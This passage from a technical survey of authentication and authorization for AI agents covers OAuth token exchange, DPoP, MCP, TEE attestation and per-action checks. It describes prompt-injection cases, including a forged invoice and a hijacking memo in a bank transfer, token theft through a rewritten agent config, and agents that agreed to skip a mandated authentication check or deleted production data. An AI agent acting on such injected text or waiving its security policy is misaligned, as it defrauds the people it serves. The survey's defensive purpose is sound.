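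The draft is less strict about keys than its general rule suggests, because it also allows the JWT-SVID, a SPIFFE credential that anyone holding it can use until it expires. Kasselman and colleagues don't discuss DPoP by name, but they refer implementers to the OAuth security guidance and FAPI 2.0, which both include it.

### Putting the person and the agent in one token

A workload identity does not show whose authority an agent is using. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes an agent that uses an employee's own token to reach a customer database. If a malicious web page gets the agent to export the customer list, every log records the employee running an ordinary export. Darinor believes most agent software still works this way, but gives no figures.

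The IETF published a remedy in January 2020 as RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. A program sends the authorization server a token it already has and asks for a different one. The request contains a `subject_token`, which represents the person, and may contain an `actor_token`, which represents the program acting for that person. The server can then issue a token that identifies the person in the `sub` field and the program in the `act` field.

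Suppose the invoice agent passes its payments to a second agent, run by an accounting firm, that knows the bank's formats. The invoice agent sends the payment agent a token meant for it. The payment agent presents that token to the bank's authorization server together with its own credential. At 11:00 it receives a new token:

```
{
  "iss": "bank-authorization-server",
  "sub": "company-owner",
  "act": {
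    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "invoice-agent"}
  },
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment",
    "creditor": "Lindqvist Paper",
    "amount_eur": 1200
  }],
  "exp": 1796468700
}
```

The outer `act` names the current actor and the inner one names the agent before it, so the bank's log can record the whole delegation chain. Under RFC 8693, however, the earlier actors are only for information, and the payments interface must base its decision on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. A bank that wanted to refuse payments that had passed through an agent it distrusted would need its own rules.

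Implementers haven't agreed on which field should hold the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues use `client_id`, which has room for only one agent. A newer draft that Lombardo describes, *Transaction Tokens for Agents* by Ashay Raut, uses the `act` field and adds another, `agentic_ctx`, for limits on what the agent may do.

### Narrowing authority at each handoff

The payment agent's token permits much less than the invoice agent's. It allows one payment to one supplier and expires at 11:05. The `authorization_details` field comes from an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a client request permissions this specific. The table assumes that a thief steals each credential as soon as it is issued, that no credential is tied to a key, and that the thief can order a payment of €4,900 every ten seconds if the credential allows it.

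| Credential | What it allows | Lifetime | What the thief can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's password | Everything | Until the owner changes it | The whole account |
| The invoice agent's token | Payments of up to €5,000 each | One hour | €1,764,000 |
| The payment agent's token | €1,200 to Lindqvist Paper | Five minutes | Nothing, though the supplier may be paid more than once |

The payments interface can also compare the body of each request with the token. If an intruder changes the payee in transit, the body no longer matches the token, even if the agent did not sign the body.

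RFC 8693 allows a new token to carry narrower permissions than the old one but doesn't require it. The authorization server has to check that the new token permits no more than the old one, and a carelessly configured server could issue a broader token. Someone also has to choose the limits. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the owner's instruction into specific permissions, but their draft doesn't cover that step. If the planning happens after the agent has read a malicious invoice, those permissions may include a specific one to pay the attacker.

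The same principle applies inside a service. The bank's payments interface may consist of a dozen small programs, and if they pass the agent's access token along, any one of their logs can leak it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token when a request enters the service. The transaction token contains the details of one transaction and doesn't work as an access token, so someone who finds it in a crash report can't use it to start another payment or raise the amount. They also advise tools never to forward the token an agent sent them, but to exchange it for one meant for the next service.

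Some payments need a fresh decision from the owner. CIBA, the existing standard for asking a user through a separate device, assumes that the client knows in advance when to ask. Lombardo acknowledges this as a gap, because often only the bank can tell that a payment is unusual. In a proposal by Rosomakho, Campbell and others, the bank answers a request for an unusual payment with a signed challenge. The agent passes the challenge on, the authorization server obtains the owner's approval, and the agent receives a token valid only for that transaction. This prompt could catch the €4,800 payment to a new account if the owner reads it.

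### Withdrawing access before a token expires

A resource server that checks a signed token by itself does not need to contact the authorization server. If a thief steals the invoice agent's token at 11:10 and the company discovers the theft at 11:12, cancelling the token at the authorization server will not stop the payments, because the payment interface will keep accepting the token until it expires at noon.

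The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP, originally the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol) lets services notify one another of security events. The bank's payments interface subscribes to a stream of these events. When the company or its security provider notices the theft, it sends a signed message that, for example, the session has been revoked or the risk level has changed. The interface then refuses the token or requires a new one.

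In the theft example from the last section, a thief with a bearer token could take €1,470,000 in fifty minutes. If a CAEP message takes effect at 11:12, the thief gets 12 payments, or €58,800. A token with only five minutes left would have limited the loss to 30 payments, or €147,000, even if nobody had noticed the theft. Kasselman and colleagues present short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. CAEP can reduce the loss further, but only if someone detects the theft within minutes.

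Their draft makes subscribing optional and requires a service that does subscribe to act "without undue delay", but it sets no specific time limit. CAEP was also developed around human users' sessions. Lombardo and three co-authors have proposed a companion, WISE (Workload Identity Security Events), for events such as when a program's key is replaced or its machine is no longer trusted.

### Where NIST and the OpenID Foundation stand

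In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asks the public how AI agents differ from other software agents and how existing standards might need to change for them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post that draws on the replies, largely agrees with the standards authors. In it, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo recommend building on OAuth and SPIFFE, and say DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft. They want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates it.

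They are more cautious about consumers. A company can run SPIRE on servers it controls, but a bank has little control over the assistant on a customer's phone, and may not be able to tell the two apart if they share a password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is at an early stage in its work on credentials for such agents. NIST also warns against relying on human approval, since people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. This is a serious weakness in the challenge proposal if an owner's agent pays forty invoices a day.

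The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper, which Darinor cites, recommends delegation over impersonation. But in its March reply to NIST, an OpenID Foundation working group (2026) describes the identity layer as "still maturing in its use and deployment". The group sees a gap between the detailed control people expect from it and what companies have put in place. Lombardo is more optimistic, pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' programs sign in with workload identities instead of fixed API keys.

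### What MCP requires, and how far DPoP has spread

The Model Context Protocol matters because so many agents use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the number at the start of the year.

Under the 28 July revision of the MCP specification, a protected MCP server acts as an OAuth 2.1 resource server (Model Context Protocol, 2026, authorization pages). A client requesting a token must state which server the token is for, and each server must check that a token was meant for it (Model Context Protocol, 2026, security rules).

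The revision also made six changes to authorization, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as clarifications of established OAuth practice. Clients must check which authorization server sent a response, if the response includes that information, and may not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another. Clients that register automatically must declare whether they are web or native applications. The remaining changes clarify how clients find the right authorization server, ask for further permissions and obtain refresh tokens.

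None of the six covers DPoP, and neither do the two official Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization extensions, which are for programs that work without a user and companies that manage access centrally. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, says that MCP and OAuth 2.1 both recommend sender-constrained tokens. But servers can ignore a recommendation and accept bearer tokens, so a thief could steal and use the invoice agent's token even if the server it connects to follows every mandatory rule.

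Another change affects credentials indirectly. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol no longer has sessions, and a server that needs to link calls issues a handle that the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. Language models usually write these arguments, so the model will usually see the handle. If a server accepted the handle as proof of identity, it would break the rule that keeps credentials away from the model.

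Good figures on what servers do are scarce. In *Agent authorization, on the record*, Brennenstuhl compares 39 public MCP servers with 23 requirements of the July revision, for a total of 897 combinations. By 3 November his project, letsauth, had an observation for 611 of them, or 68%. Its scanner only reads the metadata that servers publish, so it can show what a server advertises but not whether the server would refuse a stolen token. Brennenstuhl calls the project an early preview, and his overview gives no figure for DPoP. The firmest evidence of DPoP in use comes from outside the agent world, where WorkOS reports that the social network Bluesky requires it for every authorized request.

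The OAuth working group is still deciding how a server should indicate that it requires DPoP. An authorization server can already publish the signature algorithms it accepts for proofs, but this indicates only that DPoP is available. A client without DPoP may not discover that it is required until a request fails. On 3 December, Shekh-Yusef (2026), in *Cal for adoption*, asked the group whether to adopt a draft that adds a metadata field for this requirement. Replies are due by 17 December. The field would make it easier to require DPoP without confusing clients, which is probably necessary for wide use among agents that connect to servers they haven't used before.

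### Which agent the credential identifies

Critics object that these credentials often identify the host application rather than the agent that chose the action. A desktop assistant or an agent platform may run hundreds of agents behind a single OAuth client. Under MCP, a client can identify itself by the web address of a document that describes it. If the host application uses one address for all its agents, the bank receives the same `client_id` whether the request came from the agent that pays invoices or the one that books travel. Tigera, a network security company, complains in *MCP’s Auth Hardening* that the July changes only strengthen how a client authenticates to a server. Agent identity, delegation and audit remain outside the specification.

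Kasselman and colleagues would answer that this is a fault in how companies apply the standards. In their draft, the identifier belongs to the agent and goes into the token. The audit log must record that identifier along with the person the agent acted for, the action and the decision. A travel agent and an invoice agent that share a client would break these rules.

Following the rules gets laborious when a platform hosts thousands of agents, since an administrator at the bank might have to register each one. In August, Carleton (2026), who works at Anthropic, proposed a way to avoid this in *Workload Authorization Grant*. The platform gives every agent an identifier that it never reuses, and signs a statement naming the agent requesting access. The bank decides once to trust the platform, then applies its own policy to each agent. The current version (Carleton and Campbell, 2026), whose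 co-authors include Nick Steele of OpenAI, limits the method to agents acting on their own behalf. The invoice agent acts for the company's owner, so it would need a further mechanism for delegation.

Other engineers doubt that workload identity is enough. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, argues that no existing standard gives agents a lasting identity anchored in hardware, and that without one an operator can pose as any number of separate agents. SPIFFE doesn't prevent this, because whoever runs a SPIRE server can issue as many identifiers as they like. This hardly matters to a bank that knows the company behind the invoice agent, but it would matter in a public marketplace where participants don't know who runs each agent. By contrast, Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, apply WIMSE to agents. Drake's draft lapsed on 24 November and Ni and Liu's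 on 1 September, but IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, so neither lapse amounts to a rejection.

Other proposals are circulating, including two unrelated ones called AAuth that Flanagan (2026) describes in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, wrote one, which is now feeding into work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. The OAuth group spent part of the autumn examining whether its long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*).

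Existing identity standards handle attribution well. If an agent has its own identifier, its actions can be traced to it, and the bank can block it without blocking every other agent on the same platform. The standards are weaker on what the identifier stands for, because an agent's prompt or model can change without changing the identifier, as is also true of an ordinary access token. Kasselman and colleagues allow the issuer to examine the agent's configuration before each renewal, but they don't require it. In the SPIRE example, the rule covers only the user account and the software image, so it would miss a prompt that the agent downloads after starting.

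These credentials don't stop a misled agent either. Short lifetimes and narrow permissions limit the damage, sometimes to a single payment, but the agent still decides which payment to request.

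## The case for attesting the hardware and code an agent runs on

A workload identity is only as reliable as the software that confirms it, and a DPoP proof shows only that the sender has a certain key. Engineers who work on confidential computing, which uses TEEs to protect data while a program is processing it, conclude that the bank should find out which code controls a key before accepting that key.

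### Why a valid key can mislead

An intruder who alters the invoice agent's program can send payments to their own account with valid DPoP proofs. Keeping the private key in a hardware module makes it harder to copy, but the intruder doesn't need a copy because the altered program can still sign with the key. Mutual TLS wouldn't stop them either, nor would a signature over the request body, since the altered program writes the body before signing it.

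Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE workload credential while running a compromised model on a machine someone has tampered with. The credential identifies the agent that should be at the other end, and attestation adds evidence that the software there is still what the company deployed.

*Trust Is the Next Bottleneck*, a June 2026 talk at the Confidential Computing Summit, describes an attack in which a malicious software package rewrote the configuration of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacker then silently intercepted OAuth tokens, and the stolen tokens looked legitimate to the services that received them. The speaker compares this with magnetic-stripe payment cards, which criminals cloned at scale until banks moved to chips. The comparison suits hardware-held keys better than attestation,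 since a chip card mainly proves that it holds a secret.

A better argument in the talk is that services can respond to a TEE flaw once researchers publish it. The flaw gets a public identifier, the manufacturer issues a patch, and services can then require evidence of the patched version. When a bearer token leaks, the first sign may be a theft committed with it. The argument only covers published flaws, because an attacker who finds one and keeps it secret can exploit it before anyone knows, as a token thief can.

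### How a TEE keeps the rest of the machine out

The invoice agent's rented server is a virtual machine, one of many that share a physical computer. A program called the hypervisor divides the computer among them, and on ordinary hardware it can read all their memory. The company therefore has to trust the hypervisor, the firmware, the cloud provider's administrators and the data centre staff. With a TEE, according to slides by the cloud software company Nutanix, the company would have to trust only its own code, the operating system inside the TEE, a small amount of firmware and the processor's manufacturer.

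Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP each put a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key the hypervisor can't obtain, and decrypts data only inside the chip. Encryption alone wouldn't stop a hostile hypervisor from overwriting or rearranging the encrypted pages. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and blocks writes by anyone else, while TDX places a small module signed by Intel between the hypervisor and the protected machine. The hypervisor still controls when the machine runs, so the hosting company can always switch the agent off.

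*Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to withstand an attacker who controls every layer of the host's software or passively reads the memory chips. The designs explicitly do not cover active tampering with the hardware, such as inserting a device on the memory bus.

Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. Nvidia's H100 and later models have a confidential mode that blocks the host's access. The protected virtual machine checks a signed report from the GPU and then opens an encrypted channel to it. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a platform in which such a channel protects the model's weights, prompts and results. An invoice agent that ran its own model would need to supply evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. Intel sells a service that checks them together, as EigenCloud's *Verifiable Agent Trust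 using Intel and Google Cloud* explains.

### Remote attestation step by step

In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force published a common vocabulary for attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It opens with a case much like an AI agent's, in which a bank's system will not transact with another system unless that system is known to be in a good state. The RFC divides the work of attestation among several roles.

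| Role | Task | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The protected virtual machine that runs the agent |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly | Intel or AMD |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements of approved software | The publishers of the agent and of the software beneath it |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values and issues a signed result | A service the bank runs or hires |
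| Relying party | Decides what to allow | The bank's authorization server |

The procedure starts when the virtual machine does:

1. The processor hashes the initial contents of the virtual machine's memory. Each layer of software then measures the next one before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the agent.
2. Later, when the agent wants a token, the verifier sends it a fresh nonce.
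3. The agent passes the nonce to the hardware and requests a report. The hardware signs the measurements and the nonce with a key that the software in the virtual machine cannot read.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks the firmware version and confirms that debug mode is off, because that mode lets the host read the memory.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values and signs a result.
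6. The authorization server applies its own policy to the result and issues a token or refuses.

TDX keeps the later measurements in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. When a layer measures a component, the processor computes a new value from the old one:

*R*<sub>new</sub> = SHA-384(*R*<sub>old</sub> ‖ SHA-384(component))

The final value depends on every component and their order. A malicious program can add its own entry after it starts, but it can't remove the entry the previous layer made for it.

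The nonce stops an intruder from altering the software and then resending a report recorded before the change. A timestamp would be simpler, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. Even a fresh report covers only the moment the hardware signed it, and the software could change immediately afterward.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to get the evidence to the verifier. In the passport model, the agent sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to several services. In the background-check model, the agent gives the evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model suits an agent that deals with many services, because each service only has to trust the verifier and doesn't have to understand Intel's or AMD's evidence formats. The background-check model gives the bank fresher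 information, but the bank has to contact the verifier each time.

### Binding a key to the measured code

So far the bank knows that approved software is running somewhere. It doesn't yet know that this software holds the key in the DPoP proof. The signed report can supply the missing link, because TDX and SEV-SNP reports both contain a 64-byte field that software inside the TEE may fill with any data it chooses. The invoice agent generates a new key pair in protected memory and fills the field like this:

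```
key_hash    = SHA-256(public key)       32 bytes
report_data = key_hash || nonce         64 bytes
```

The hardware signs this field together with the measurements. If the approved program is written to include only the hash of a key it has just generated, and never to export the private key, a matching report shows that the program holds the key. The bank can conclude this only if it knows how the program behaves, because a program that accepted keys from outside would produce an equally valid report.

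*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses the same technique to let users confirm that a published safety filter processed both their message and the agent's answer. A program inside a TEE puts a hash of the message and answer into the attestation report.

For the invoice agent, the token request at 11:00 now includes the owner's authorization code, a DPoP proof and the TEE report. The authorization server makes its usual checks and has the verifier appraise the report. It then compares the key hash in the report with the hash of the key in the proof. If the hashes match, it writes that hash into the token's `cnf` field, where DPoP already requires it. The payments interface needs no changes because it receives an ordinary DPoP token. The table shows how this arrangement handles several attacks.

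| What the attacker does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Controls the cloud server and tries to edit the running agent | The processor blocks access to the agent's memory |
| Changes the program on disk and restarts it | The measurement changes, and the authorization server refuses a new token; the old key vanished with the old process |
| Sends the agent's genuine report with a different key | The key hash doesn't match |
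| Sends yesterday's report | The nonce doesn't match |
| Runs an unaltered copy of the agent in another TEE | The report is valid, but the attacker still needs the owner's approval or the company's credentials |
| Exploits a bug in the agent while it runs | The launch measurement stays the same, so the bank notices nothing |
| Sends a malicious invoice | Every check passes |

Attestation can't replace the identity systems of the previous section, because anyone who can obtain the program can run an unaltered copy in their own TEE and get a genuine report. Birkholz and colleagues similarly point out that proving a laptop is healthy doesn't show that it belongs to the company, so a network also needs something specific to the device or its user. Otsuka and colleagues say that attestation makes cloning harder but doesn't prevent it.

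A company can also use attestation to control the release of an existing secret, such as the agent's refresh token or mailbox credential. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, describes containers that receive their secrets only after a verifier has approved the environment. The IETF's *TWI WIMSE-CREDS Profile* (2026) applies this to a workload whose many processes share one identity. Every process receives an encrypted copy of the same credential key. A separate key store releases the decryption key only to processes that have passed attestation, and they decrypt the credential key inside the TEE, so an intruder who copied only the encrypted version could not use it.

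Standards for connecting attestation to tokens are still drafts. *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a signed statement in which an attester vouches for one running copy of a client and its key. The client shows the statement to an authorization server without telling the attester which server it is contacting. A mode in the October version combines this with DPoP, so the client can use one key and one proof for both. The draft covers attesters in general, so a bank that wanted TEE evidence would have to accept only attesters that check for it.

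Work on workload identity is at a similar stage. *WIMSE Extensions for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak, 2026) presents the Confidential Computing Consortium's analysis of where the WIMSE architecture needs extending for programs in TEEs. *WIMSE Attestation* (Reddy and Ritz, June 2026) proposes adding attestation alongside WIMSE's existing identity and proof tokens.

Products have moved ahead of these drafts. According to EigenCloud, Google's Confidential Space runs a program in a TDX virtual machine and returns an identity token that contains the verified hash of the program's code. A bank could write a rule that checks that hash today. But the Confidential Computing Summit speaker says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each solve the problem only inside their own cloud, and that no portable method ties attestation to an agent's identity across all three.

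### What a measurement can cover

A measurement can cover anything that exists as a fixed file before the agent starts. For an ordinary program, this is nearly everything that matters. But an agent's behaviour also depends on a model, which may run elsewhere, and on text it receives after it starts.

| Part of the agent | Can the bank check it in advance? | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Program and libraries | Yes | Bugs in the approved version |
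| Settings and a fixed list of tools | Yes, if the agent can't change them later | Changes to tools that run on other machines |
| System prompt | Yes, if the measured program loads it before starting work | How the model will apply it |
| Open model weights on the agent's own GPU | Yes, from a hash of the files | How the model will respond to new text |
| A model behind another company's service | No | Which weights the provider runs, and with what instructions |
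| Invoices, emails and tool results | No | Whether their content is true |

Measuring model weights takes time. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A server that hashes two gigabytes a second needs 70 seconds to measure it, which is acceptable once at startup but not before every payment. Systems such as Omega, described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), avoid repeating the full measurement by measuring only the components added since the last report.

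The row on outside models probably matters most in practice, because many companies use a model through a provider's web interface. Attestation can then show that the agent's program contacts the right address and asks for a particular model, but not what answers the request. The provider could run its own service in a TEE and publish evidence, and the measured program could refuse to proceed without it. Otsuka and colleagues describe another approach, SVIP, which also works only if the provider takes part. It turns a model's internal calculations into a signal that lets a user check which model produced an output.

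Kurtz and Krawiecka propose extending measurement to tools. If the agent loads a fixed set of tools at the start of a session, the attestation report can cover all of them, and the bank can see that no others are available. They call this speculative and warn that tools that are harmless individually may be dangerous together, for example by providing a way to copy data out of the company. The invoice agent has such a pair, since one tool reads attachments from strangers and another orders payments.

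Huang, Kao and colleagues point out in *Exia* that standard attestation checks a program when it launches and does not detect attacks that corrupt its memory afterwards. The American research organisation MITRE has published a draft *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), which includes rules on how often to repeat attestation and controls specific to AI workloads. Repeating attestation helps only if the new report covers something that can change after launch, because a second report on the original launch image will match the first even if an intruder has since taken over the program.

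### Who keeps the list of approved measurements

Even a small change to what is measured produces an entirely different hash. If the company adds a sentence to the system prompt, the verifier can't distinguish the change from an attack until someone gives it the new reference value. The same happens with each security patch. If the bank has 2,000 business customers, each with its own agent, and each agent changes twice a month, the verifier needs 4,000 new reference values every month. A missing value stops a company's payments.

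No single party can supply all the reference values. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a common format for these values, which may come from manufacturers, distributors or the owners of the devices. For the invoice agent, Intel or AMD would publish values for the processor's firmware, and the cloud provider would publish values for the virtual machine's firmware. The agent's developer would publish values for the program, and the company would have to supply the value for its own prompt.

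Ideally the bank could check these values independently by building the software from its source code and comparing hashes, but often this isn't possible. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google builds its virtual machine firmware with private tools, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Customers must trust the measurement Google gives for the firmware, although one purpose of the TEE was to avoid relying on the cloud provider.

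An outdated list of known-good measurements is also a risk. If the list still includes last year's version of the agent, an intruder can start that version, obtain a valid report and exploit a bug that the developer has since fixed. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) requires known-good measurements to come from trustworthy sources and stay up to date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the freshness of these measurements among the factors that determine how strong the evidence is.

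A company can reduce the work by measuring less. Its program might accept any system prompt that the company has signed, so the list needs only the program's hash and the signing key. The company could then edit the prompt every day without telling the bank, but the bank would learn only that somebody with the signing key approved the prompt. Birkholz and colleagues also allow for verifiers that accept a range of values, such as any firmware version above a certain number.

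All these arrangements shift trust to whoever approves new versions. An attacker who slips malicious code into the developer's release process will get that code's hash added to the list like any other. Kurtz and Krawiecka acknowledge that the assurance depends on how rigorously the signing authority examines the code before signing it.

### Four designs for attested agents

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), published in November, is the newest and most complete design. It adapts passkeys, the hardware-held login keys that many people now use instead of passwords. A passkey requires a human gesture each time, so an agent can't use one on its own. Ganesan gives the agent a separate program, the authenticator, which holds a different key for each service and signs on the agent's behalf. The model never has access to a key. It also can't choose which service a signature is for, because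 the software around it reads the address from the live connection, much as a browser does for a passkey.

The authenticator converts the evidence from different kinds of hardware into four levels, so that a bank can write one rule for all of them:

- AL3: the keys and the agent's code are inside a TEE, and the verifier has checked the measurement.
- AL2: the keys are in dedicated hardware, but nothing isolates the agent's software.
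- AL1: the operating system stores the keys without special hardware, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity.
- AL0: the keys are in ordinary software.

A person signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, the minimum level and an expiry date. The invoice agent's mandate might allow payments of up to €5,000 at one bank, require AL3, and require the owner to use their phone to approve any payment to a new account. The service issues a short-lived DPoP token only after checking the mandate, the signature, the level and a counter that reveals cloned keys.

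Ganesan applies the design to five real incidents and expects it to block three and contain two. In one of them, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, which hardware-held keys would have prevented. Ganesan has not built a full authenticator, so these are judgements rather than test results. The explanations for these outcomes rely on hardware-held keys, narrow mandates, human approval and controls outside the agent, and none depends on measuring the agent's code. The incidents therefore support hardware-held keys more than software attestation. On a laptop, the design typically reaches only AL2. The hardware there can't identify which process requested a signature, and an intruder with administrator rights can defeat software that tries to do so.

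CrossGuard, by Praneeth Kamalaksha Patil, is designed for companies that use several clouds. According to Otsuka and colleagues, it ties each agent's identity to its TEE through attestation records on a blockchain. Another protocol lets an Intel TDX machine and an AMD SEV-SNP machine verify each other without a shared authority. This would help the invoice agent if its payment agent ran in another company's cloud. Otsuka and colleagues report no measurements of CrossGuard's speed or security, and they note that the journal that published it is unrelated to the former Elsevier title of the same name. For now, CrossGuard is weak evidence that the cross-cloud problem can be solved.

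*Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (Barros, 2025) proposes keeping the key off the agent's machine. Mobile operators already protect billions of secret keys in SIM cards and their built-in successors, eSIMs. Under the proposal, an operator would hold an eSIM profile for each agent in secure hardware in the operator's data centre. To prove its identity, the agent sends the challenge to the operator's gateway with an attestation token. The gateway checks the measurement, the token's validity period and the hardware signature, and the secure hardware then computes the response. Without attestation, anyone who could reach the gateway as the agent could use the key.

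The gateway can also limit how often an agent signs, and the operator can cut the agent off immediately. But a limit as loose as Barros's example of ten authentications a minute would not stop the thief in the earlier examples, who needs only six. The proposal is conceptual, with no prototype or test. It also conflicts with current mobile standards, which tie each eSIM profile to a physical chip in a device and assume that the device has a radio. And with DPoP, the agent would need the operator for every payment, so a gateway outage would stop all payments.

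Nagabhushanaradhya's OIDC-A, from September 2025, concerns how an agent presents its evidence. It extends OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, with fields for an agent's type, model, provider and running instance. A further field, `agent_attestation`, contains the evidence or a reference to it:

```
"agent_attestation": {
  "format": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:eat",
  "token": "eyJhbGciOiJF..."
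}
```

Under OIDC-A, the service that receives the attestation evidence checks the signature, compares the measurements with known-good values, and verifies the nonce and the time. It may use a separate attestation endpoint to help. However, OIDC-A only recommends the attestation field. It requires the model's name, but only as a text string, so an agent could declare one model and run another. The listed checks also don't compare the key in the evidence with the key the agent uses, so an attacker might pass off another machine's evidence as their own. OIDC-A is one person's specification and reports no trial.

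None of the four has a published test of an attested agent in operation. Cloud providers already sell TEEs and attestation services, but the claim that these together give agents a secure identity rests so far on design arguments.

### Integrity of code and integrity of purpose

Otsuka and colleagues object that attestation does not detect when someone has misled an agent. A TEE confirms that the running code is the code the company loaded. If a malicious invoice causes the model to pay a false account, the same code is still running, and the TEE protects it from interference while it makes the payment. Otsuka and colleagues call it a "category error" to assume that cryptographic correctness implies correct meaning.

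Kurtz and Krawiecka, who favour attestation, explain why agents differ from the programs attestation was designed for. If a program follows fixed rules, knowing its code is almost the same as knowing what it will do. But a language model's next action depends on text that arrives after its code is checked, so a bank can verify every one of an agent's files and still be unable to predict what payment it will make.

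Advocates of attestation sometimes overlook that it does not stop prompt injection. The Confidential Computing Summit talk discusses a June case in which text in the memo field of a €0.01 transfer hijacked an AI agent at the bank Bunq. An attested and sealed channel would not prevent this attack, because the memo is part of a genuine transfer and the channel would deliver it to the model intact. According to one slide, such a channel makes the attack impossible, but an appendix to the same talk includes the caveat that attestation does not stop a legitimate agent from falling for a prompt injection.

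The advocates' best reply, also in the appendix, is that the company should put fixed rules inside the TEE, between the model and its tools, and tie them to the agent's attested identity. A tricked model could then still issue any request, but the program around it would carry out only what the rules allow. Unlike ordinary software, attestation can give the bank evidence that these rules are in place and that nobody on the host has switched them off.

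An experiment that Kurtz and Krawiecka cite supports enforcing such rules outside the model. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues gave two agents a policy of authenticating each other before they cooperated. In one run, the agents agreed to skip the check in one direction, apparently because the models treated the policy as negotiable. If a measured program had enforced the check in ordinary code, the agents could not have skipped it.

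The strength of this reply depends on the rules. A €5,000 limit allows the €4,800 payment to the attacker's account. A fixed list of approved accounts blocks it, but also blocks the first payment to any new supplier or to any existing supplier that really has changed banks. If the company wants its agent to handle those cases, it needs a way to judge whether an invoice is genuine, which measuring the code doesn't provide.

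## The case for checking what each action means

DPoP and attestation checks still pass after a malicious invoice has fooled the agent. Suppose the invoice agent orders two payments. One sends €1,200 to Lindqvist Paper for an order the company placed. The other sends €4,800 to an attacker who forged an invoice in Lindqvist's name. Both requests come from the same program on the same machine, with the same token and proofs signed with the same key. They differ only in the amount, the account number and the reason for paying, so blocking only the fraudulent payment requires checking those details.

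Otsuka and colleagues say that current mechanisms authenticate the container and not the content. The container is whatever carries the agent's identity, such as a token, a certificate or a signed description. The content is the model's weights, the system prompt and the intent behind the next tool call, which together determine how the agent behaves. An agent can authenticate successfully and then act outside its mandate a moment later because of a prompt injection, a hallucinated tool call or a change in behaviour between model versions.

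Their clearest example involves a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A hijacked agent that copies a sensitive database can still give a valid proof that it was authorized to open that database. Better cryptography would make the proof more convincing but would not reduce the harm done by the copying.

Checking what each action means is useful even when there is no attacker. A long task gives an agent many chances to drift from its goal, misread a tool's output or improvise around an obstacle. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call tool calls that diverge from what the user intended "rogue actions", whatever the cause, and note that agents have already emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases.

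Checking actions also means the company doesn't have to recognise attacks. A filter that scans documents for malicious instructions has to anticipate how attackers will phrase them. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes limiting what the agent can do instead, so that the phrasing doesn't matter. The check treats a payment to an unknown account the same way whether the agent was tricked by instructions in English, in Finnish or in white text on a white page.

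### A term without a settled definition

Google Cloud's "semantic governance policy" feature compares an agent's proposed actions with the user's intent and with constraints the customer has written in ordinary language. In one of Google's examples, an agent looks up a credit report that nobody asked for, although the user has the right to see it.

Other engineers use "semantic" differently. In *SecureGARD* (2026), it refers to what an action does, not the name of the tool that does it. A company's bank connection might offer "create payment", "schedule transfer" and "add standing order". A rule about sending money covers all three, whereas a rule that names only "create payment" misses the other two. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, focuses on shared vocabularies that let two companies interpret a limit on an agent's authority the same way. Kainan and Hershman (2026),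 in *Agentic process evidence*, apply semantic policies to the logs of coding agents after the agents finish but before anyone releases the software. Checking afterwards wouldn't suit payments, which are hard to recall once sent.

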